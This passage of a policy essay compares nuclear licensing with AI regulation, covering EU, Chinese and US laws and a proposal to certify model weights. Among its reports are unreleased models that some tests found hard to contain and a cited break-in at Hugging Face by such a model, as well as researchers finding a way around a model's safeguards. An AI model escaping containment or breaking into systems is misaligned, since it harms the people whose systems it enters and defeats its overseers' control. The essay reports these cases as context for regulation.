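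The reviews reached different conclusions about whether Edison should have requested a licence amendment to install the steam generators. NRC inspectors found a minor violation. Edison had moved a stress calculation to a different computer program and treated this as an adjustment to its existing method, when it was a change to a different method. The inspectors concluded that the change would not have needed approval anyway.

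The inspector general, however, found that at least 14 methods in the safety report had changed and that Edison's screening mentioned none of these changes. The inspectors had also relied on the NRC's approval of methods for "similar" applications at other plants, although the regulation requires approval for the "intended" application. The inspector general found no assurance that the NRC had been right in 2009 to accept that Edison needed no licence amendment. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office said that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the agency would not have approved the design.

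Dean (2015) gave the NRC's final answer in *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. He decided that Edison's conclusion was consistent with section 50.59, and that Edison had shown the NRC had approved the new method for the intended application. Dapas and colleagues also considered the rule adequate. They thought the error could not have affected the answers to the eight questions, because it arose during design and nobody recognised it. The NRC penalised Edison under a different rule for failing to verify the design.

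That defence is convincing as a reading of the rule, but it exposes a weakness in letting an operator decide whether a change needs a licence amendment. The operator has to rely on engineering analysis to judge whether a malfunction becomes more likely, and at San Onofre the analysis was wrong. If the operator had applied for an amendment, NRC specialists would have seen the design before installation. They might have challenged the flow model, although the former official who was sure of this was speaking with hindsight.

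The inspector general also found problems with the safety report, which the eight questions depend on. Edison had made many changes to the old steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the report. In two NRC branches, staff had reviewed only five of the 21 most recent safety-report updates within the required 90 days, and nine had waited more than a year. An operator can't reliably judge whether a change departs from the approved plant if the plant's description is out of date. A company that screened its own changes to an AI product would face both difficulties.

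### Licence amendments at Vogtle

San Onofre's operator had considerable freedom to make changes, while Vogtle's licences fixed much more detail. The number of amendments to Vogtle's licences is a measure of the burden this created.

The certified AP1000 design has several tiers of information. To depart from Tier 1, the company needs an exemption from the design regulation as well as any licence amendment the change requires. It can change much of Tier 2 without the NRC's prior approval, under a test similar to section 50.59. But under the original rules, changes to a third category, "Tier 2∗", always required an amendment. Some entire documents were in this category, so the company needed the NRC's permission even to edit a bibliography.

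By August 2023, the NRC had completed 195 amendment requests for the two Vogtle units, about one every three weeks since it issued the licences. Of these, 104 also involved an exemption from Tier 1. A single request could amend both licences. For example, the NRC's *Tier 1 and Tier 2∗ Editorial and Consistency Changes* (2018) announced amendment 125 to one licence and amendment 124 to the other.

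The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 days by 2016. The NRC then set targets for its staff, and over the whole project it finished 63% of the reviews in under 180 days. It later created a faster process for simple requests and completed two such reviews in 46 and 63 days. Even that process could not take much less than 35 days, because the law normally requires 30 days for public comment. If an AI regulator made the exact wording of a system prompt part of the licence and followed the same procedure, it would take at least a month to approve a correction to one sentence, unless it treated the correction as an emergency.

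The NRC says its work caused no unnecessary delay to construction, though it was assessing its own performance. The company could also ask to start building a changed design before the review ended, but had to agree to restore the approved design if the NRC refused the amendment. Even so, the plant's operator and the industry's trade association both asked for a quicker way to handle changes that matter little for safety.

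A well-designed licence would probably require fewer than 195 amendments. These were the first plants to complete the Part 52 process, and the NRC has acknowledged that it put more information into Tier 2∗ than it would today. In response to a 2017 request, it added licence conditions that let the company use set criteria to decide whether some Tier 2∗ changes needed approval. Some amendments also saved work later by merging or removing construction checks, which cut the list for Unit 3 from 875 to 398.

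### Changes to the rules in 2026

Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, took effect on April 29, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* describes it as an optional framework meant to suit a wider range of reactor technologies, so companies can still use Parts 50 and 52. The Code of Federal Regulations requires technical specifications under Part 53 to limit the amount of radioactive material in the plant that could cause an unacceptable release. Such a limit can apply to reactors without high-pressure water or conventional steam generators.

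Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations also has its own version of the eight questions. It keeps the test of a "minimal increase" in the consequences of an accident. An operator also may not, on its own authority, downgrade safety-related equipment to a lower class or reduce the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) by more than a minimal amount. An operator that removed a backup system would therefore have to consider the loss of a layer even if it calculated almost no increase in risk.

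In July 2026, the NRC proposed a broader overhaul of reactor licensing, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Power Magazine reports that the proposal would revise Parts 52 and 53 to deal with design changes during construction and operation, including changes the NRC itself orders. The proposal follows an executive order directing the agency to set stringent thresholds for design changes once construction is under way, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

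## What do AI laws and bills regulate, the model or the system?

Most AI laws don't give officials the power to decide whether an AI model or system may be used, as the FAA does for aircraft and the NRC does for reactors. But these laws still have to define what they apply to, and lawmakers writing a future licensing law would probably borrow their definitions. American laws mostly regulate large models and the companies that train them. The EU has separate rules for models and systems, while China regulates services offered to the public.

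### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is an essential component of a system but isn't a system by itself. It becomes one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own product has duties for both the model and the system.

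The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many systems. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines use a rough test of whether the model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can apply these additional duties to a model below the threshold if that model is as capable as the most advanced ones.

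None of this is an approval. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument, but the decision only determines which duties apply. The Commission's main powers come later. It has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, and under Article 93 it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The rules for a system depend mainly on what people use it for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that an agent built on another firm's model creates two regulated objects, often with a different company responsible for each. For Larch Claims, the developer would be responsible for the general-purpose model and the insurer for the system. The insurer would become a provider of the model as well only if it modified Larch heavily, which the Commission takes to mean using more than a third of the original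 training compute.

Larch Claims would be a high-risk system if the insurer used it to assess customers' risks or set their prices for life or health insurance. Answering questions about a policy would not by itself make it high-risk. Nannini and colleagues note that most agents share the same basic design, in which a language model calls tools. The law treats them differently depending on the field they work in, the actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes and tests code usually is not. The Act doesn't define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically about agents.

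The high-risk rules come closest to an approval process. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements such as risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For most stand-alone uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider makes this assessment itself. An outside notified body assesses certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

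Under Annex VII of the Act, the certified artifact is the AI system. A notified body examines the system's technical documentation before issuing a certificate, which must identify the system and state any conditions on the certificate's validity. The documentation covers the system's purpose and version, the hardware and software it interacts with, and the arrangements for human oversight. If other ways of checking prove insufficient, the notified body can also get access to the trained model and its parameters.

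These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that forms part of products under existing safety laws. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. For now, the EU enforces its rules on models more fully than its rules on high-risk systems.

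### China's filing requirement

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

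Although it is called a "filing," the process works as an approval. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials review the application and test the service, and the national office makes the final decision. The company can't legally open the service to the public until it finishes this process. Baidu, for instance, began limited testing of its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August, after the authorities had cleared it.

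A company files more than a description of its model. The application includes:

- a report on the company's own security assessment
- the service agreement with users
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data
- the list of keywords that the service blocks
- the questions the company used to test the service

TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, sets out what the assessment should show. The company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

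The test results depend on both the model and its filters, so the filing resembles an approval of the weights with their safeguards. However, the law refers to a "service", and the regulator's public list identifies each filing by the name of a model and a company. A user can't tell from that list which version of the model or the keyword list the officials tested, and an inspector would need the application itself to find out.

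A product that directly calls a model with an existing filing can use a lighter procedure called registration. Its operator registers with the provincial office, without repeating the full assessment of the model, and must display the model's name and filing number in the product. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 filings, and provincial offices had registered 105 products. If the developer of Larch had filed it in China, another company could register a travel assistant that sent its questions to Larch. Larch Claims would probably need its own filing, because it runs on a copy of Larch that the insurer has trained further.

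### State laws in the United States

California came close to regulating models in combination with other software. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill applied to "covered models", which initially meant models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It also applied to a "covered model derivative", which could be any of the following:

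- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had modified after training, other than by fine-tuning
- a copy with too little fine-tuning to count as a new covered model
- a copy combined with other software

Larch Code would have been a derivative under the last item. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model or derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have judged that risk itself. Many companies considered the bill too strict, but even it did not require a licence.

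SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has no category for derivatives. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than that much computing power, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists other ways legislators narrowed the bill, such as excluding models below the threshold. The law still defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system, wording that SB 1047's drafters had already borrowed. Read literally, that definition could include the whole product, but the threshold depends only on training.

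Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

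New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this prohibition. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers can already register with the state, and must report incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits check the company's conduct, and the law does not require a certificate to release a model.

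The think tank CSIS compared state bills with laws abroad in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This helps to explain why so few definitions deal with filters or scaffolding, because a law that requires a company to publish its own risk framework can let the company describe them there.

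### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines an AI model as the set of parameter values or weights, calculated by machine learning, that define a particular mathematical function from inputs to outputs. This is the clearest example of a definition based on weights. Under it, the insurer's adapter would create a different model because it changes the function, but a new system prompt would not, because it changes only the input.

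DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. One objection concerned its effect on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, but not those on using or deploying them. The boundary between model and system would therefore have helped determine which government could regulate what.

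The sponsors introduced a shorter bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It replaces the definition based on weights with a reference to section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code. In the 2024 edition of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), that section defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system but does not define "artificial intelligence model". If Congress passed the bill without correcting this, a court would have to work out the term's meaning from other clauses. One of them describes a "model weight" as a parameter "in a frontier model", which implies that the model contains the weights and perhaps other things too.

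The FRONTIER Act puts most of its duties on the company. Any developer of a frontier model, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would have to publish a report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would also need a risk framework, an annual audit and a registration. It could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without the registration, which resembles a licence in that respect, but the government wouldn't assess any model before accepting it. The form covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must pay a fee.

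The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organisation". This outside assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks adequately. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* contrasts this with the ordinary audit, which checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The government would license the assessor, but the assessor's report would not be a licence for the model.

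The bill is more precise about how to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could then renew it on a new finding. The order would have to identify the developer and the model. Unless it stated otherwise, it would also apply to versions made by fine-tuning the model, merging it with another or storing its weights at lower precision, and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

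The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or make it depend on specified safeguards. For example, an order could suspend Larch Code and leave Larch Chat running, or allow both only with a certain filter. A licensing law could use the same wording to describe what it permits. The bill leaves open who must obey when another company holds a copy. The order would extend to the insurer's fine-tuned version, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. An insurer that ran its own copy independently might not be in any of these groups.

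The bill would also limit state regulation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill aims to override. Among other things, the bill's text would bar states from imposing new requirements that developers obtain certification or other approval before releasing a model, if those requirements relate to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI systems. If the bill became law, a state could not license Larch as a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, but it might still regulate how an insurer used Larch Claims.

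Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill regulates an "advanced artificial intelligence system", but it identifies the system by the same training threshold that other bills use for a model, and it defines "system" broadly enough to include a model, a program or a tool. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the weights, training data, code and "interface engine". Nobody could deploy the system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

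The bill makes testing a condition of release but sets no pass mark. If the tests showed that Larch could help someone build a weapon, the developer would receive a report on the danger but could still release the model. The bill leaves the question of approval for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan that includes recommendations on certification and licensing.

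Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block certain models judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether "model" would include safeguards. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) later cited a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

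Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that the government could block a model's release only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas an approval system would require the company to make its case before release.

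The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July, comes closest to regulating the deployed system. It would cover software, hardware and tools that use AI to operate autonomously, if the computing power used to develop them would cost more than $100 million. The duties would fall on companies that operate this technology, or a system that incorporates it, offer it to others through an online service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company could therefore be responsible for an agent even if it had not trained the underlying model.

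Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users and shut the technology down. The Department of Homeland Security could order it to take these steps after an incident such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The bill does not require approval before release.

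*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that the House would take no action on AI before the November election. None of these bills had become law by early December, and any still unpassed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The table compares them with the laws already in place.

| Law or proposal | Object | Who has the duty | Trigger | Type | Status in December 2026 |
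|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Model | Model provider | Placing it on the EU market | Disclosure and risk management | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | System and its purpose | Mainly the system provider | Sale or first use | Self-assessment or outside certificate | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China, filing | Public service, listed by model | Service provider | Public launch | Approval in practice | In force |
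| China, registration | Product that calls a filed model | Product operator | Public launch | Lighter approval | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Developer | Release or incident | Disclosure and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | Large developer | Release or incident | Disclosure and incident reports | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | Large developer | Release, incident or yearly audit | Disclosure, incident reports and audit | Starts in 2027, audits in 2028 |
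| Great American AI Act | Weights | Developer | Release or incident | Disclosure and audit | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier model | Developer, in three tiers | Release, incident or imminent risk | Disclosure, audit and emergency orders | Sent to House committees in July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)) |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "System" defined by training compute | Developer | Release outside the company | Compulsory testing, no pass mark | Sent to a Senate committee in 2025 |
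| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Most advanced models | Developer | Release of an unsafe model | Duty of care and power to block | In negotiation, reportedly on hold |
| Kill switch bill | System, including software and tools | Large operator | Operation or incident | Shutdown capability and orders | Introduced in July |
| Anthropic's proposal | Model | Developer | Imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block through a court | Circulated privately, then leaked |

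### What the definitions leave out

Most of the American definitions identify a model by the computing power used to train it. A system prompt or scaffold can change what the product can do, but it adds nothing to that total. Larch Chat and Larch Code would contain the same frontier model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos also share one, despite their different safeguards. A threshold can also miss a capable model that took less computing power to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, whereas the European Commission can designate a model that falls below its own threshold.

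A legal definition can deliberately disregard a model's safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control. A model counted even if its developer gave users a version with safeguards against those uses. The definition also included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its approach would suit a regulator who wanted to know what the weights could do if the filters failed.

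Other laws and bills address safeguards through the duties they place on developers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes commitments on safeguards. The Great American AI Act draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act dropped that provision, so a broken filter would count only if it led to another listed incident, such as actual harm or a loss of control.

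In June 2026, the government restricted two AI models because of a weakness in the safeguards around one of them. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

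The American laws cover scaffolding even less. The FRONTIER Act excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This protects the model's developer when someone else's faulty software causes an accident, but the bill places no matching duty on the company that wrote the software. Suppose a small firm connected Larch to a set of hacking tools and sold the result as an agent. The firm would not be a frontier developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act because it has not trained a frontier model, and its revenue would be too low for the kill switch bill to apply. In the EU, the firm would be the provider of a system, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply only if the agent's purpose were on the Act's list. SB 1047 would have counted the agent as a derivative of Larch but still placed most of its duties on Larch's developer.

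## Why approve the weights?

A regulator could deal with a firm that connects Larch to hacking tools by examining Larch before any firm can build on it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for doing this. It adapts the FAA's type certification to AI and assigns the work to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which would regulate "precisely the model itself" and not the systems or applications that companies build from it. The plan applies to models that developers intend to train with more than 10²⁶ operations.

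### Five phases

Salvador divides the process into five phases. A developer can't move on until the agency has accepted the documents that close the current phase.

| Phase | What happens | What the agency needs or issues at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer and the agency discuss the design informally | A report of the planned training compute |
| Before training | The developer applies to train the model, and a board checks the application | Training authorization |
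| Training | The agency monitors training while both sides plan the tests | Certification basis, certification plan and finished model |
| Compliance | The developer tests the model, and the agency checks the evidence | Deployment card and instructions for continued safety |
| Post-deployment | The developer reports incidents, and the agency inspects | No final document, but the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate |

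To get a training authorization, the developer describes the model's architecture, training data and safety measures, and the security of its data centres. It also states how much computing power each stage of training will use and predicts the model's performance at several points during training. A board of independent experts and agency officials checks the application. The agency uses the predictions to decide how strict the safety and security measures must be, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its later predictions. The board could also halt training, for example if a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further.

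The certification basis is the list of requirements that the finished model must meet. In aviation, these can be as exact as a minimum climb gradient of 1.2% for a twin-engine aircraft at a certain point after take-off. The AI agency would write general requirements into its regulations and add special conditions for unusual models, as the FAA did with 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. If Larch learned to use the web unaided, a special condition might require it to respect the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. Salvador doesn't draft the general requirements, and thinks writing a complete list may be the hardest part of the plan. An AI regulator would have to anticipate harms that nobody has seen yet, without the decades of accidents that aviation regulators can learn from.

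The developer then runs the planned tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, so it can repeat any of the developer's tests. Salvador suggests that the agency keep its choice of tests secret. If the model fails, the developer can submit more evidence, change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests, or ask for approval in a narrower setting.

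The developer and the agency periodically retest the model with the latest elicitation techniques (methods for bringing out the most a model can do) instead of regularly renewing the certificate. The developer must also tell the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety or security problem, but it can usually keep the model running while the agency decides how much to retest.

### How the setting of use returns

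Although Salvador wants to regulate only the model, the plan refers to the deployment setting at almost every stage. The application for training authorization must describe the planned deployment environment, such as a public website or a connection for other companies' software. The requirements depend on "deployment categories", which Salvador compares to categories of aircraft. A model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements on bias than one open to the public. Open release, limited access and military use would each need their own requirements.

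The tests depend on the setting too. Testers should use the elicitation methods that people could use in the planned environment and take current scaffolding into account. The evidence may include filters and other guardrails. The deployment card states the conditions under which the developer may use the model, and every other use is illegal. The card can also require monitoring, human oversight and shutdown procedures. If Larch's card allowed a chat assistant but not an agent with a shell, Larch Code would be illegal even though it ran on approved weights.

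Salvador's approach is close to an aircraft type certificate with its operating limits. It saves work because the limits can describe a whole class of products, such as public chat assistants, without specifying each product's system prompt and filters. But filters could differ greatly within a class, so the agency would have to decide how much variation its evidence covers.

### Theft and open release

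A thief who copied Larch's weights would get the result of the developer's expensive training, but not the filters, monitoring and account limits on the developer's servers. Salvador points out that someone could steal a new model before any company had built a product with it, so rules for products would not yet apply. Citing a RAND report, Salvador warns that even large investments in security may not keep out a state. The plan would therefore give each data centre a security level based on the resources of the attackers it could resist, and require higher levels for more capable models.

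The security conditions would make theft harder, whereas approving the weights would not. But the risk of theft still affects which evidence a regulator should want. Tests of Larch Chat with its filters on may show that it refuses dangerous requests, but they reveal little about how a stolen copy would respond without those filters.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, cut off users, update its safeguards and withdraw it, but loses these powers over downloaded copies. They add that further training can remove a model's built-in refusals, and that a company can detect this and revoke access only if it hosts the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that developers have no common standard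 for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can release what another would consider too dangerous. They want developers to publish advanced models only after showing that they can manage the risks. A weights licence could make that a legal requirement.

Such a licence also has a weakness when the weights are released openly. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the original model doesn't carry over to versions that other people make from it. Larch's certificate would exclude these versions if it covered only the original files, but if it covered them all, the regulator would be approving models that didn't exist yet. As a partial answer, Salvador says testers should consider fine-tuning the model themselves when a developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune them. The approval would then take some account of what other people could turn the model into.

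Operating limits are harder to enforce on published weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 21.2% had documentation that mentioned an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for limits on use. A government could make its limits binding on every user, but inspectors would still struggle to find out what people did with a model on their own computers.

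Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers and prohibit the release of weights in the top one. Each system would go in the highest tier that any of four measures called for: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. Autonomy depends partly on scaffolding. Larch Chat only answers messages, while Larch Code can work through a long task by itself. To place the weights in a tier before publication, a regulator would therefore have to assume the most autonomy anyone could give them.

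Restricting open release would also make it harder for people to run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and check researchers' results. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions would make countries that can't train advanced models more dependent on foreign providers, and would push some users towards unmonitored services. As evidence that people evade such controls, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. This is only indirect evidence about licensing weights, which are much easier to copy than chips but also much easier to get legally from another country. The legal foreign supply is the more serious problem, because if one country refused to license a model's release, developers elsewhere could still publish models of similar capability. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run and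 retrain models, and combine them with legal liability and international oversight.

### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights.

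Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech. As Mark and Scher read the case, the appeals court declined to extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. They compare weights to object code because weights instruct a machine, and people don't discuss individual weights as they discuss an algorithm. But *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, and other courts have found that code can be both functional and expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. An opponent of licensing could argue that a language model's function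 is to produce language, so a court can't separate its function from its expression.

If weights counted as speech, requiring a licence to release them would be an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts can accept such a system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Salvador's plan is hard to reconcile with that last condition because it requires the developer to demonstrate safety.

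The government wouldn't need these procedural protections if a court found that the law regulated only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content. But a test of whether Larch gives instructions for a biological weapon is hard to separate from the content of its answers. Mark and Scher acknowledge that a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, but they think regulators could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The Court has never decided, however, whether software or a language model's output is speech.

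Licensing the hosted product instead of the weights might not avoid the dispute. Mark and Scher also regard a restriction on API access, which lets other companies' software use a model, as an administrative prior restraint.

### A small number of fixed objects

Regulators can examine a few models more thoroughly than thousands of products. Salvador expected only a few certification projects a year because training a frontier model is expensive. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Toh and Jain say that many models on such sites are versions of a comparatively small number of original releases. One thorough test of whether Larch can help with biological weapons could inform decisions about every product built on it, including products from small companies that couldn't afford the test.

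This advantage may not last. Salvador cites a projection that a model with the capabilities expected at 10²⁶ operations, which cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028. The agency would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to catch dangerous models. Salvador also assumed that developers release a new generation every one to two years, but Anthropic's much quicker releases of Fable suggest that even a few developers could create a lot of work for the agency.

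Weights are also easier to specify than a product, because companies rarely change them after release. An agency that keeps a copy can repeat a test on the same weights months later, and any further training would clearly produce a different artifact.

### Models used only inside the developer

Many current legal duties begin when a model is released or sold, so a developer that uses its best model only internally may never trigger them. Salvador considers internal use one of the most dangerous cases because outsiders know so little about it, and argues that rules for downstream products can't cover it.

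*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some tests. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face.

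These reports are a good reason to require approval before release, but a weaker reason to certify the weights. A model that employees use also has prompts, tools and permissions, and it can't break into another company's computers unless something connects it to them. A regulator could require approval of that internal system even though nobody sells it. During training, however, the developer may not have decided how to use the model, and the regulator may have little to examine except successive versions of the weights. Salvador's training authorization is useful then because it lets the agency set conditions before the finished model exists.

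Enforcement would still be difficult, because the developer could secretly copy a model after training and give the copy to its engineers. Salvador notes that large training runs are hard to hide, but thinks inspections alone may not solve the problem of secret internal use, and recommends legal protection for employees who report it.

### Testing for the worst case

Larch's weights produce no output until someone runs them, and the output then depends on the prompt, the tools and any further training. Some researchers conclude that safety isn't a property of a model at all, which would count against approving weights. A supporter of approving them can reply that the regulator should ask how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled user, which worst-case elicitation is meant to measure.

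Suppose *w* is a set of weights and *s* is a setting, made up of a prompt, tools and perhaps some further training. Let D(w, s) measure how much the model helps with some dangerous task in that setting, and let L be the most help the regulator will accept. The weights pass if

max D(w, s) ≤ L, for all settings s in S,

where S is the range of settings the regulator cares about. If Larch passes and Larch Chat's setting belongs to S, Larch Chat needs no separate test for that danger. The result doesn't cover a different kind of failure, such as Larch Claims giving a customer the wrong policy details.

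Salvador would generally limit S to the methods available in the planned deployment environment, so tests for a hosted assistant might leave out fine-tuning if customers couldn't do it. But a thief wouldn't be limited to those methods. Salvador mainly deals with theft through security requirements, so the tests might not show how dangerous a stolen copy would be. If the regulator wanted the certificate to cover stolen copies too, it would have to test every model as if the developer were going to publish it.

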